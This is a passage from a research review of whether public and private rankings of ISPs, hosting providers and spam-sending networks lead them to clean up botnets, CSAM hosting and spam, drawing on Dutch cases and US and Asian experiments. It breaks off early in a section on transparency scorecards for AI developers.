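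The private comparison and its closed meeting took place during this period, so the figure is consistent with van Eeten's account that the worst ISPs improved after seeing their results. It is equally consistent with other explanations, such as the 2009 agreement or the clean-up programmes that KPN and Ziggo, the two largest ISPs, were running by late 2011. Blocked access to the sinkholes probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the Dutch spam ranking improved at around the same time.

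Sending more reports may also achieve little if ISPs act on too few of them. *Statistical evaluation of the impact of the Pilot* (Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2015) found that European countries with new national support centres did not clean up faster than others. About one percent of Windows computers were infected at any moment, roughly a hundred times the number of notifications the German and Spanish centres had sent. The AbuseHUB evaluators thought the Dutch effort was probably at least ten times too small. They suggested that a public body offer customers a single clean-up tool, as Germany did, because ISPs were still paying for customer support, the main cost of each clean-up.

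The European researchers also found surprisingly similar infection levels among ISPs in the same country. They took this as a sign that ISPs follow what their peers and public authorities expect of them. Those expectations could help a comparison work, but they may also lead ISPs to improve together without one.

### Pressure from regulators

Regulators could be responsible for some of the improvement credited to measurement. The earlier spam-trap study linked lower infection rates to membership of the London Action Plan, which the Internet Governance Project describes as a loose network of public agencies from 27 countries that enforce spam laws. The plan did not rank ISPs or deal with botnets directly. If the link is real, it suggests that official attention can reduce infections even when no comparison is published.

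The link was stronger among large ISPs, as one would expect if officials find large companies easier to reach. But in one of van Eeten and colleagues' statistical models, membership on its own appeared to go with more infections rather than fewer. This weakens the finding less than it might seem to, because the model allowed the effect of membership to depend on a country's education level and software piracy. The figure for membership alone therefore describes a country where both are zero, which doesn't exist.

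A more serious problem is that no country joined or left during the four years of data, so the researchers could not check whether infections fell after a country joined. Van Eeten attributes ISPs' work against botnets to soft government pressure and appeals to a "duty of care". Dutch ISPs faced this kind of pressure both before and after AbuseHUB opened.

### From computers to household devices

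Botnets later spread to cameras, routers and other household devices. Mirai, the best-known malware of this kind, infects devices by trying manufacturers' default passwords. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) tracked Mirai infections at 342 ISPs in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020. Subscriber numbers explained 55 percent of the variation in infections, but infection counts could still differ a thousandfold between ISPs of similar size.

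The researchers tested whether ISPs reduced Mirai infections by closing the network ports, the numbered entry points through which Mirai spreads. More than three-quarters of the ISPs had become less exposed in this way, but the researchers found no significant effect. They also tested whether cleaning up abuse in general helped. The quarter of ISPs that had reduced Windows malware the most had 29 percent lower Mirai infection rates than the quarter that had reduced it the least. For other malware on household devices, the gap was 48 percent.

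This suggests that an ISP with a good abuse desk can handle new threats as well as old ones. Noroozian and colleagues could not prove this, because they had no direct data on what the ISPs did and inferred their efforts from falling infections. Another explanation may be that customers who look after their computers also look after their cameras. The result on ports shows how a comparison can mislead, since ranking ISPs by how many ports they had closed would have rewarded a measure with no detectable benefit.

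A randomised trial gives stronger evidence about what an abuse desk can achieve. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* reports on 220 customers of a medium-sized ISP whose devices were infected with Mirai. When the ISP quarantined customers and told them why, 92 percent of the infections were gone within 14 days. Email alone had no observable effect. Two ISPs could therefore receive the same abuse feeds and contact the same number of customers but get very different results if one quarantined customers and the other only emailed them.

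### The end of AbuseHUB

AbuseHUB's members agreed on 17 April 2024 to disband the association that ran it. SIDN's *Abuse Information Exchange disbands after 12 years* (2024) explains that many members now had their own systems and no longer needed a shared one. Over its lifetime the association had passed on details of at least 600 million incidents.

By then the Netherlands had another clearinghouse, which six Dutch organisations had opened to all Dutch organisations on 14 February 2022 (Breedijk, 2022, *Dutch Security Information Clearinghouse started*). Its remit is wider, covering vulnerable systems that criminals have not yet broken into as well as abuse. According to SIDN's *Dutch Security Report Portal promotes cyber-resilience*, it sends reports directly to ISPs and hosting providers, and to trusted bodies that pass them on to their members.

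## Two Dutch lists of hosting companies, one used in private talks and one published

Criminals use hosting providers' servers for fake banking pages, malicious software, botnet control and images of child abuse. They sometimes rent the servers, but much of this activity runs on ordinary customers' servers that they have broken into. Security companies long ranked the Netherlands near the top among countries hosting malicious content. Van Eeten attributes this partly to the country's unusually large hosting industry and partly to a few bad companies.

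Dutch authorities compared hosting companies twice. In the mid-2010s they used a private list to press the ten worst, and nothing measurable changed. In 2020 the justice minister sent parliament a report naming the companies that hosted the most child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and some of them later changed a great deal. Publicity may not explain the different results, because the two efforts also dealt with different crimes and came with different amounts of government pressure.

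### How the researchers found the ten worst

The police, the Public Prosecutor's Office and the Authority for Consumers and Markets asked van Eeten's group which ten Dutch hosting providers had the highest concentration of criminal activity in their networks. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) describes the method.

The analysis started with eight abuse feeds from 2014, covering malicious software, phishing (fake pages that steal passwords), botnet control servers, child sexual abuse material and police takedown requests. About 93 percent of the entries appeared in only one feed, so dropping a feed would have lost most of its entries.

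The researchers had counted infected internet addresses for ISPs. That works badly for hosting because many websites can share one address, so a server with one phishing page would count the same as a server with fifty. They therefore counted each combination of a domain name and an address for hosting companies.

As with ISPs, they then had to adjust for size. Van Eeten reports that a few simple measures of size explained over 84 percent of the variation in abuse among hosting providers, so police working from a list of raw counts would mostly have gone to the largest companies.

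But hosting has no obvious equivalent of an ISP's subscriber count, because one customer may rent a small share of a server and another dozens of whole machines. The researchers used three measures of size: all the addresses a company announces to the internet, the addresses that actually host something, and the number of domains. Each is biased. Counting all addresses makes the abuse rate look too low for a company with many idle ones. Counting domains makes a free web host look too small, because many of its customers may share a single domain.

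Dividing the number of abusive domains by addresses instead of total domains can reverse a ranking. Suppose company A has 100 abusive domains, 10,000 addresses and 50,000 domains in total, while company B has 60 abusive domains, 20,000 addresses and 6,000 domains in total. A has the higher rate per 1,000 addresses (10 versus 3), but B has the higher rate per 1,000 domains (10 versus 2).

The researchers ranked the companies separately for each feed and each measure of size, which gave 24 rankings. They merged these with a Borda count, a voting method that gives each company points for its place in each ranking. The merged list shows the order of the companies but not how far apart they are.

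Only seven of the 20 worst companies on the merged list stayed in the worst 20 under all three measures of size. Other choices changed the list less. Sixteen of the 20 remained when the researchers counted addresses instead of domain–address pairs, and 14 remained when they gave more weight to the larger feeds. Many companies on such a list could fairly object that a different measure of size would have taken them off it.

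The company in last place had a weaker defence because it was also among the slowest to get abuse removed. Even so, Noroozian and colleagues warned against calling a company negligent or criminal on its score alone. A company that rents out bare servers has much less control over what runs on them than one that manages a shared server for its customers.

Still, companies' own choices make a difference. Van Eeten describes a study of 1,259 shared hosting providers in which the tenth with the most up-to-date software had a quarter as many phishing sites as the tenth with the least up-to-date software.

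### Letters, visits and no visible effect

The authorities wrote to the ten companies and visited them to ask how they planned to improve. One company refused to meet. When the researchers measured again after the talks, they found no discernible effect. The worst company was still the worst, one had got worse, others had improved their position a little, and a few new companies had entered the top ten.

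With only ten companies and no control group, the researchers could have missed a small improvement. But regression to the mean alone would usually have made the ten look somewhat better, so the lack of any clear improvement suggests that any effect was small.

The worst ISPs, by contrast, had improved after a closed meeting. One difference is that there are far fewer ISPs than hosting companies. In most countries, fewer than ten ISPs serve over 90 percent of the market, and their staff know each other. The Netherlands has over 1,000 hosting providers, many too small to send anyone to a meeting. The ten hosting companies had little of what Van Eeten argues voluntary programmes depend on: established relationships, peer pressure within a known group, and some publicity.

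Customers could not see the list, and even if they had, probably few would have left a company over harm to other people, as with ISPs. Shared hosting is also a competitive business with low margins, so extra spending on security is hard to justify.

The authorities also had no legal way to put more pressure on the ten, so a high abuse rate was embarrassing at most. *Evaluating Hosting Provider Security Through Abuse Data and the Creation of Metrics* (Noroozian, 2020) explains that EU law did not hold hosting providers liable for their customers' misuse as long as they responded to legal requests to take down harmful content.

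Some companies may not have been embarrassed. So-called bulletproof hosting providers knowingly serve criminals, advertise in underground markets and offer protection against takedowns, so appearing on a list of the worst hosts may bring them customers.

The list did prompt some action from companies that were not on it. Several hosting providers that already took abuse seriously began trying to organise better data for the whole market, along the lines of AbuseHUB. In 2017 van Eeten thought it was too early to say whether they would succeed.

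### How one bad host chose which complaints to act on

In September 2020, Dutch investigators raided a hosting company with a long-standing reputation for abuse and copied its records. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) analyses 1.3 million complaints the company had received since August 2011. It does not name the company or say whether it was on the police's list.

The company passed on only 2.6 percent of the complaints to the customers concerned. More than three-quarters of all complaints were about copyright or trademarks. The company passed on 9.7 percent of the rest. The table compares what the company did with the priorities in an industry group's guidelines.

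| Type of complaint | Priority in the guidelines | Share passed on to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM and other harmful content | Critical | 45.6% |
| Botnet control and attacks that flood a network | High | 11.1% |
| Malicious software, phishing and password guessing | Medium | 8.6% |
| Spam | Low | 19.0% |
| Port scanning and comment spam | Very low | 3.9% |
| Copyright and trademarks | Varies by country | 0.4% |

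Spam complaints got much more attention than their low priority would suggest because many mail systems use Spamhaus's blacklist. If a provider ignores a listing, Spamhaus can extend it from one address to a whole block and eventually to the provider's entire network. In December 2011 the company wrote to a customer, "Spamhaus listed your IPs, and we didn't care." By then Spamhaus had listed every address the company had, and thousands of people could no longer send email. The company passed on 60 percent of Spamhaus's spam complaints and 84 percent of its botnet complaints.

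The company handled other categories of complaints similarly. One copyright service sent 126,085 complaints, but the company messaged customers only four times in response. When the Dutch copyright watchdog BREIN complained, however, the company demanded immediate action from customers, explaining that it could not risk trouble with "these people". It also largely ignored tens of thousands of automated reports of password guessing from individual server owners. Bijmans and colleagues found only four customers whom the company had cut off over abuse. All four had launched attacks that flooded networks with traffic and also disrupted the company's own network.

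So the company mostly acted when the person complaining could damage its business. But in an earlier experiment on the wider market, which van Eeten describes, about half of the hosting providers contacted dealt with the abuse, and the sender's reputation made no difference. Ordinary companies may respond to a well-documented complaint from anyone, while a company like this one responds only to a threat, and a police letter with no legal power behind it would not have been much of one.

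The company's handling of CSAM complaints changed as the government became more involved. It passed on 66 percent of them to customers in 2019 and 85 percent in 2020. It also set up a website for takedown requests, and 94 percent of the complaints filed there reached the customer quickly. These percentages may be too high, because staff had probably deleted some emails from those years and may have mostly deleted complaints the company had ignored. But the company also passed on a high number of CSAM complaints in those years, so deleted emails are unlikely to explain the whole change.

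This improvement cannot be a reaction to the published list, because the raid took place in September 2020 and the list came out in October. The company may have expected to be named, because the government and the industry had been discussing greater openness since 2018. More direct government pressure is an equally good explanation.

### What the published list measured

The Netherlands has for years hosted a large share of the world's known CSAM. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting such material, traced 79 percent of the links it found in Europe in 2019 to the Netherlands. Most of this material was on legitimate image-sharing sites. The hosting company's customer was usually the site's owner, and the offender was one of the site's users.

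A meeting of officials, companies and academics in March 2018 led to an agreed norm that the hosting industry should remove CSAM within 24 hours of a notice. The participants also wanted more openness about which companies hosted it and how fast they removed it. The Delft group began building a monitor that autumn. In June 2020, Justice Minister Grapperhaus warned that time was running out for the companies. The first public edition, *CSAM Hosting Monitor* (Lone, Gañán and van Eeten, 2020), went to parliament that October.

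The monitor used data from EOKM, the Dutch hotline. Its staff checked whether the material at each reported link was illegal and on a Dutch server. If so, they sent a notice to the hosting provider and, where possible, to the site owner. The researchers looked up which company was responsible for the server and counted the links.

To measure removal speed, hotline staff revisited a sample of links by hand at least 24 hours after the notice, and again after 48 hours if the material was still there. The sample deliberately included companies with few links. Staff decided doubtful cases in the companies' favour. For example, if they sent a notice on Friday and the material was gone on Monday, they recorded it as removed within 24 hours.

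The monitor, unlike the police's list, did not divide its counts by company size. The researchers checked and found that size could not explain the results. Of the four companies with the highest counts, only Leaseweb was also among the country's largest, and it had far less CSAM than NForce, which topped the list. But a company that hosts several image-sharing sites is more exposed than one that mainly hosts shops, and the counts don't correct for this. Removal speed is fairer in this respect because it is a percentage of the links checked, but it still depends heavily on the site owners, who usually do the deleting.

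In the first edition, NForce accounted for 174,652 links from January to August 2020, or 94 percent of the total, up from 72 percent in the last months of 2019. KnownSRV, IP Volume and Leaseweb each had less than 3 percent in 2020. The second and third editions, both titled *CSAM Hosting Monitor* (Lone, Gañán and van Eeten, 2022, 2023), cover 2021 and 2022 respectively.

The table gives full-year counts from the later editions and the results of all three removal checks. A dash means the company was outside the top five that year or a check included few or none of its links. Telegram Messenger is a hosting company unrelated to the messaging app.

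| Company | Links, 2020 | Links, 2021 | Links, 2022 | Removed in 24 hours, Aug 2020 | Removed in 24 hours, Dec 2021–Jan 2022 | Removed in 24 hours, Nov–Dec 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NForce | 216,183 | 269,423 | 1,559 | 86% | 100% | 78% |
| KnownSRV | 5,938 | 8,570 | 10,850 | – | 83% | 58% |
| IP Volume | 5,558 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Leaseweb | 1,907 | – | – | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| HostSlim | – | 2,602 | 4,976 | – | 38% | 96% |
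| Telegram Messenger | – | 2,552 | 7,112 | – | 6% | 87% |
| Amarutu | – | – | 30,895 | – | 9% | 4% |
| All companies | 233,041 | 294,975 | 60,423 | 84% | 87% | 40% |

Naming the companies gave them a reason to check the data. In autumn 2021, IP Volume compared the hotline's records with its own and found notices that were missing from the researchers' data. The error had made every company's total too low, but correcting it left the top five unchanged. NForce disputed its 78 percent for late 2022. Its own logs showed that it had removed everything in time, and it thought the hotline's browsers had displayed saved copies of deleted pages.

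### Did naming companies change what they did?

NForce changed the most. It had already removed 86 percent of the sampled links within 24 hours before the first edition appeared, and by the end of 2021 it removed all of them. It then asked the image-sharing sites that attracted CSAM to leave. In late January 2022 the hotline found no links at NForce. Lone and colleagues call this a direct result of the joint effort by government and industry, and think the companies would probably not have changed without it.

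Some companies also pressed their customers to prevent uploads of CSAM. EOKM offered a hash-checking service, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded picture with those of known CSAM so the site can block matches. Four of the 20 sites with the most CSAM had adopted it before the first edition was published, three of them hosted by NForce and one by Leaseweb. These four sites accounted for about 13 percent of the links. EOKM kept later sign-ups confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether naming companies led more sites to join or whether the service reduced uploads.

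The companies that did badly in the second edition offer a better test of publication, because the researchers checked them again later that year. Four companies had at least ten links in both checks and removed less than half of them within 24 hours in the first. Telegram Messenger's 24-hour removal rate rose from 6 to 87 percent, and HostSlim's rose from 38 to 96 percent. Amarutu's fell from 9 to 4 percent, and SpectraIP's stayed at zero.

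Of the two improvements, Telegram Messenger's is the more convincing. One website appears to account for most of its links in both checks, and the share removed within 24 hours rose from under 1 percent to 88 percent, so that site or its host did start removing material faster. HostSlim's links seem to have come mostly from different websites in the two checks, so it may just have acquired a more diligent customer.

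Publication alone was not enough to make every company improve. KnownSRV had appeared by name since the first edition, yet its count rose every year and its removal rate fell from 83 to 58 percent.

Government contact may explain more of the pattern. Lone and colleagues observe that the companies the government focused on responded, while the problem moved to companies it had not effectively engaged. They suggest this may be why Amarutu did so badly, since the second edition had named it but officials may not yet have focused on it. However, the companies officials focused on were already removing material before the effort began, so they may have been more willing from the start. The ministry had also sent Telegram Messenger a letter saying it was among the 15 companies with the most CSAM, but in the next check over 90 percent of its sampled links still stayed online for more than 48 hours.

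The government was also setting up a public authority to oversee the removal of CSAM, so the companies faced possible enforcement as well as bad publicity, while the ten companies on the police's list faced neither. Almost no legitimate business wants to be associated with CSAM, so naming companies is probably more effective for CSAM than it would be for spam or phishing. Because these pressures acted together, the Dutch figures cannot show how much publication added.

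### Where the material went

Many of the sites that left NForce moved abroad, some of them to countries without a CSAM hotline. The sites had deleted material very quickly while they were in the Netherlands, but Lone and colleagues warn that the sites' new hosts might remove it more slowly or not at all. NForce's drop from the top of the Dutch list may therefore have left some pictures online for longer. A ranking by volume rewards a company for dropping such customers, even if they respond to every notice within a day.

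Some of the material may have moved to other Dutch companies, where the number of links rose from 25,552 in 2021 to 58,864 in 2022. Even if NForce's former customers accounted for the entire increase, it would equal only about an eighth of NForce's fall. The rest went abroad, disappeared, or was somewhere the hotlines did not find it. Of the ten websites with the most CSAM in 2021, nine were missing from the Dutch data in 2022.

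This change in which companies hosted the material also explains most of the fall in the national removal rate, from 87 to 40 percent. NForce accounted for about two-thirds of the links in the earlier check and had removed all of them on time. Amarutu accounted for about a third of the links in the later check and had removed almost none. Without these two companies, the rate fell only from 65 to 58 percent. The national figure alone therefore exaggerates how much less responsive Dutch hosting companies became.

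The totals also depend on who is looking for CSAM and where. Most of the Dutch hotline's reports came from other countries' hotlines, especially those in Britain and Canada, which used software to search the web. The Canadian hotline left INHOPE in March 2020 and stopped sharing its reports. In June, the month of the minister's hourglass announcement, the British hotline also began sending far fewer reports. These changes caused a large part of the fall in the Dutch count that summer, although the fall looked like a response to the minister. In 2021 the count rose again, even though the companies were doing more than before.

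Cooperative sites could even look slightly worse. The hotline kept a list of sites that removed material quickly and sent them notices without further checks. It sometimes took longer to process reports about other sites, and if the material disappeared in the meantime, the hotline sent no notice, so the monitor didn't count it.

For these reasons, a country's total can stay high while the companies on its list improve. INHOPE put the Dutch share of CSAM found in Europe at 79 percent for 2019, 90 percent for 2020 and 76 percent for 2021. New companies also kept appearing, with 52 receiving at least one notice in 2020 and 87 in 2021. Monthly counts were lower for most of 2022 but returned to about 20,000 links in December.

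The Delft researchers planned to hand their tools to the new authority, but in 2023 it was still undecided whether the monitor would continue. EU law has also become stricter. Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has required hosting companies to have a procedure for handling notices of illegal content, and online platforms to give priority to notices from officially recognised "trusted flaggers". Stricter rules and investigations may still not stop the worst companies. The company that investigators raided in 2020 was still in business in 2025, and that November Spamhaus still listed it as a network that others should refuse to connect with.

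## Experiments with published spam rankings

In the Dutch cases, officials were pressing some of the same companies that researchers were comparing, so nobody can tell how much the comparison contributed. A group around Andrew Whinston at the University of Texas at Austin ran three studies of published spam rankings, each with a comparison group. Spam was a practical measure because blacklist operators already record which internet addresses send it, and a company that sends a lot usually has infected machines or stolen email accounts. All three studies found some reduction in spam, though the reductions were mostly modest or limited to the companies with the most spam. Only one of the studies can separate the effect of publicity from the effect of telling a company about its problem.

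### A monthly top ten in four countries

In May 2011 the group launched SpamRankings.net, a monthly ranking of the ten networks sending the most spam in a country. It used raw volume, so large networks were more likely to appear. Quarterman, one of its creators, had found that people in the industry could not name the worst sources of spam. In the University of Texas at Austin's *Ranking Seeks to Protect Internet Users from Data Theft* (2011), Whinston argued that nobody wants to do business with a bank, hospital or hosting company that spammers have hijacked.

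*Reputation as Public Policy for Internet Security* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2012) compared four countries that the site covered with four that it did not. *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2013) extended the analysis, using data that ran until January 2012 and covered 1,718 networks, 1,177 of them in the ranked countries.

The researchers chose countries where they had publicity contacts, rather than choosing at random, because a ranking can't embarrass anyone if nobody notices it. They promoted the site in those countries through press releases, conferences and social media. They started with the United States in May, added Canada in June, and Belgium and Turkey in July. They matched each country with an unranked one that had a roughly similar population and amount of spam. The table shows how far average monthly spam fell in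 each country after the ranking started.

| Ranked country | Fall in spam | Matched unranked country | Fall in spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | Indonesia | 50% |
| Canada | 49% | Malaysia | 42% |
| Belgium | 56% | Netherlands | 71% |
| Turkey | 45% | Iran | 20% |

Spam fell in every country studied, by an average of 55 percent in the ranked countries and 46 percent in the others. Much of that gap comes from Iran. Without the Turkey–Iran pair, the averages are 58 and 55 percent. The ranked country did better in three of the four pairs, but if the ranking had no effect and either country in a pair were equally likely to do better, a result at least that good would still occur 5 times in 16.

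Spam fell most steeply in the Netherlands, which had no public ranking. But Dutch ISPs had signed their anti-botnet agreement in 2009 and had recently been through the private comparison, so using the Netherlands as an untreated comparison country would make publication look less effective than it was. A botnet takedown could have had the opposite effect. Tang and colleagues report that world spam dropped by a third in 2011 after Microsoft and others took down Rustock, the largest botnet on record. If some countries had more Rustock infections than others, their spam would have fallen by different amounts with or without a ranking.

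For a more precise estimate, the researchers compared individual networks, adjusting for the country pair, each network's earlier spam and its number of internet addresses. They estimated that publication reduced spam by 17,757 messages a month per network, or 15.9 percent of what the average ranked network had sent before publication (95 percent confidence interval: about 9 to 23 percent). Because spam was falling everywhere, the same reduction would be about 31 percent of what those networks would have sent during the study without publication.

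Before the site opened, networks in the ranked countries sent about half as much spam as those in the unranked countries and had more than five times as many addresses. Without adjusting for these differences, the estimated effect was 103,197 messages, and the adjustment removed more than four-fifths of that. If the adjustment was imperfect, some or all of the remaining difference may also have existed before the site opened.

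When the researchers repeated the analysis with the logarithm of spam volume, which keeps a few huge spammers from dominating the result, the estimated reduction in spam rose from 16 to 94 percent. They took this as further support because the result was even more statistically significant. But a website could not plausibly reduce spam that much, and the jump suggests that the two groups of networks differed in ways the adjustment did not capture.

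Tang and colleagues also describe the effect as growing over time. Their monthly estimates rise to about 37,000 messages in the fifth month and then drop to about 13,000 in the seventh, slightly below the first month's figure.

### Networks on the list and networks off it

The site listed only ten networks per country, so the researchers could also compare listed networks with unlisted ones. Tang and Whinston (2020), in *Does reputational sanctions deter negligence in information security management*, found that spam fell in both groups relative to similar countries, and fell more among the listed networks. They attribute the listed networks' improvement mainly to reputation and the unlisted networks' improvement mainly to greater awareness of security. The effect was stronger for large organisations and for those that provide internet access to others.

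This division is plausible but hard to prove. The site showed only the top ten, so an unlisted company could not learn its own spam volume from it. Such a company might have become more aware of spam in general, or it might have feared being listed next, which is also a concern about reputation. The 2013 paper favoured the second explanation. Some listed networks reached the top ten because of an unusually bad month, and their spam would have tended to fall afterwards anyway.

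The security chief at a medical centre told the researchers that after the centre came first in the spam ranking, staff found that one user's account had sent thousands of spam messages. They stopped it by having her change her password, and found another such account the next month. The chief said the listing had given them an extra push to stay clean. In this case the ranking both revealed the problem and made it embarrassing, and the problem was easy to fix.

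The researchers also looked for signs that companies compare themselves with the worst performer. Networks improved less when the top spammer in their country sent more, possibly because a very bad example made the other companies feel better about their own records. But this effect was tiny. In Turkey, where the worst network sent about 5 million messages a month on average, it would have reduced the estimated effect of publication by only about 1,000 messages out of 24,600.

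### Private and public reports in the United States

The Texas researchers next ran a randomised experiment on 7,919 organisations, all in the US, reported in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016). They grouped the organisations into threes, matched by industry and size, according to *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, which Brooks wrote for the university's business school. They did not contact the first member of each group. They emailed the second a private report with its spam volume, its rank among its peers and some of the internet addresses responsible. The third got a similar report and was also told that anyone could look up its results on a public website.

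The researchers then followed all three groups for six months. The private reports had no detectable effect. Among organisations told that their results were public, the quarter that had sent the most spam cut it by about a third. Smaller spammers did not improve, and Whinston thought this was probably because they considered their spam too minor to worry about. The organisations that responded most were in technology and in services such as banking, health care and education, where a reputation for poor security is especially awkward.

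This is the best evidence that publicity matters, because both emails contained the same kind of information and ranking. If companies had only needed to learn about their spam, or to see that they were behind their peers, the private report should have worked too.

Brooks gives no margin of error for the one-third reduction. The reduction also applies only to a subgroup, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will find an effect in one by chance, although this subgroup is an obvious one to examine because only a company with a lot of spam can cut a lot. The private reports may also have had a smaller effect that the study missed. Finding an effect in one group and none in another is weaker evidence that the groups differ than a direct test of the difference.

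The study by He and colleagues may, however, have underestimated the effect of publicity. They observed significant peer effects within industries after the experiment. If some organisations in the control group cleaned up because their competitors had, the gap between the groups would be smaller than the true effect.

The failure of the private emails is consistent with van Eeten's account of the Dutch ISPs. Those ISPs saw their results alongside their competitors' and had reason to expect a ministry would see them too. A US organisation had no reason to think anyone would notice if it deleted its private email. Private messages may also work better when they include a specific request, like the abuse reports to hosting providers in the experiment van Eeten describes.

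### Three rounds of emails in Asia

In 2017 the Texas group and researchers in Hong Kong ran a similar experiment in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. They included all 1,262 companies that they could find that ran their own registered network and had a valid email address. They randomly chose 631 to receive emails in July, September and November. Each email reported the company's outgoing spam and the number of phishing sites on its network, ranked the company against its peers, and linked to a public website called cybeRatings. The emails never reached 66 of the companies, so the researchers dropped these and their matched control companies, which left 1,130 for the analysis.

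*Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, a 2020 conference paper by Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, measured spam with data from two blacklists. The emails reduced spam by about 13 percent according to one of them, the Composite Blocking List, with a 95 percent range from almost zero to 24 percent. The other blacklist showed practically no difference. The emailed companies also improved by about half a place, on average, in the overall security ranking for their country, but showed no clear improvement in the ranking for their industry.

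The estimate also depends on how researchers handle companies with no spam. Choi, He and colleagues analysed the same experiment earlier, in *Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* (2018), and found a reduction of about 18 percent, significant only at the 10 percent level. Both papers use the logarithm of each company's spam count. Because zero has no logarithm, Choi and colleagues first added 0.01 to every count, while Zhuang and colleagues added 1. This choice can noticeably change the result when most companies have no spam.

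Only about 40 percent of the companies had any spam in the Composite Blocking List data before the experiment, and only 22 percent had any in the second blacklist. An average across all companies therefore understates the emails' effect on those that had a problem. Among pairs in which the emailed company had sent spam before, Zhuang and colleagues found a reduction of about 35 percent, with a range of 15 to 50 percent. The second blacklist now also showed a reduction, about 12 percent, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

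These larger figures may be exaggerated, because companies chosen for having had spam will tend to have less later anyway. In the 2018 paper, a similar distortion ran in the other direction, and spam appeared to rise by almost 30 percent among emailed companies that had previously had none. The emails probably did not cause this rise. A company at zero can only go up, and the analysis did not compare these companies specifically with control companies that also started at zero. The 2020 comparison used matched pairs, which is better, but it selected them by the emailed company's record. Some of the control companies may have had little spam to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect.

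The estimated reduction was about 15 percent after the first email, 16 percent after the second and 7 percent after the third, though the last estimate was not statistically significant. Zhuang and colleagues think companies stopped paying attention after a few months. That is a reasonable guess, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect faded. The data also end in December, a month after the last email, so they may miss a slow response.

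**Phishing sites.** The researchers found no overall effect of the emails on phishing. Only 124 of the companies had a phishing site on their networks at any time during the study, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. When the researchers analyzed ISPs and web hosts separately, they found no reduction among them and a marginally significant one among the other companies. They suggest that a hosting company has little incentive to act because the owner of the phishing site may be a paying customer. By contrast, an infected computer inside a company also endangers that company.

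Both papers report that six of the 46 emailed companies with phishing sites in one data source removed all of them within two months of opening an email or visiting the website. Without the equivalent figure for the control group, this is weak evidence that the emails or website had an effect, since phishing sites often disappear quickly anyway.

Of the 565 companies that received an email with a link to cybeRatings, 260 opened it and 76, or 13 percent, visited the website. A summary table in both papers gives the share of visitors as about 7 percent, apparently out of all 1,130 companies, half of which were controls and never received the link.

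Choi and colleagues estimate that the emails reduced spam by 44 percent at companies that opened one and by 85 percent at companies that visited the website. They calculated each figure from the average effect on all emailed companies, by assuming that the effect came entirely from the group in question. This assumption is doubtful for the website visitors, because the email itself contained the company's results and rank. A company could react to those without clicking on anything, in which case 85 percent is too high.

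### Learning, comparison and publicity

A company might clean up because it learns of a problem, because it sees that its peers are doing better, or because it fears that others will find out. The table shows which of these reasons each study gave companies.

| Group | Received its own figures | Saw its own rank | Results public | Effect on spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamRankings.net, top ten | Yes, on the site | Yes | Yes | Larger reduction than in unlisted networks |
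| SpamRankings.net, unlisted networks | No | No | No, but might be listed later | Smaller reduction |
| US, private report | Yes | Yes | No | None detected |
| US, public report | Yes | Yes | Yes | About a third less among the largest spammers |
| Asia | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 13 percent less in one of two sources |

Only the US experiment varied publicity alone. The emails to Asian companies combined all three elements, so their effect could come from any of them. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the effect to companies' fear of losing customers and falling behind their peers. But they acknowledge that the emails may have reached only operating staff, not the customers or investors whose opinions would make publicity damaging.

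The Asian and American results are hard to reconcile. Few companies in Asia looked at the public website, yet spam fell, while private reports in the United States had no measurable effect. Companies may respond to being told that their results are public, whether or not anyone reads them. Or the Asian companies may have learned more from the same email, since Zhuang and colleagues describe awareness of cybersecurity as stronger in the United States. A group of Asian companies that received only a private report would have helped to settle the question.

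No study isolated the effect of the ranking either. Both US reports contained a rank as well as a spam volume. In 2012, Tang and colleagues proposed testing this by showing some companies only absolute volumes, with the names in alphabetical order. If those companies improved as much as companies shown ranks, rankings would be unnecessary. The result would matter to anyone designing a league table, because ranks depend heavily on how the compiler adjusts for size, as the Dutch list of hosting companies showed.

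Tang and colleagues point out that less spam may not mean better security. After an embarrassing listing, a company might improve its security overall or fix only what the ranking measures. The Asian results on phishing don't show broad improvement, but too few companies had phishing sites to rule it out.

### The Spamhaus lists

The experiments followed companies for less than a year after publication. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, has spent much longer publishing rankings of the networks that host the most botnet control servers. Many of the same networks appear in its lists for 2025 and 2026. If publicity alone were enough, the worst networks would probably have left the list by now.

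The lists have no comparison group, so they cannot show what those networks would have done if the lists had not been published. A large network can also stay near the top of a list of raw counts while removing control servers quickly, because criminals can hide among its many customers. Still, the pattern fits the Asian experiment, in which hosting companies took no measurable action against phishing sites. Botnet control servers, like phishing sites, often belong to someone who is paying the host, and some hosts make their money from such customers.

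Spamhaus can blacklist a network as well as rank it. The Dutch host that investigators raided in 2020 took Spamhaus's complaints seriously because of the blacklist, not the rankings.

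## Scorecards of AI developers' safety policies and disclosures

Outsiders can count spam because infected machines send it to everyone. Misuse of an AI model mostly happens in private, between a customer and the developer's servers, so public rankings of AI developers usually grade what companies disclose, promise and document rather than how often their models are misused. But these rankings compare named companies, and two of the rankings have appeared several times, so they offer a partial test of whether AI developers respond to being ranked.

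### Who scores the developers, and on what

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns one point for each piece of information it makes public. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release.

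Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Every company could contest its draft score.

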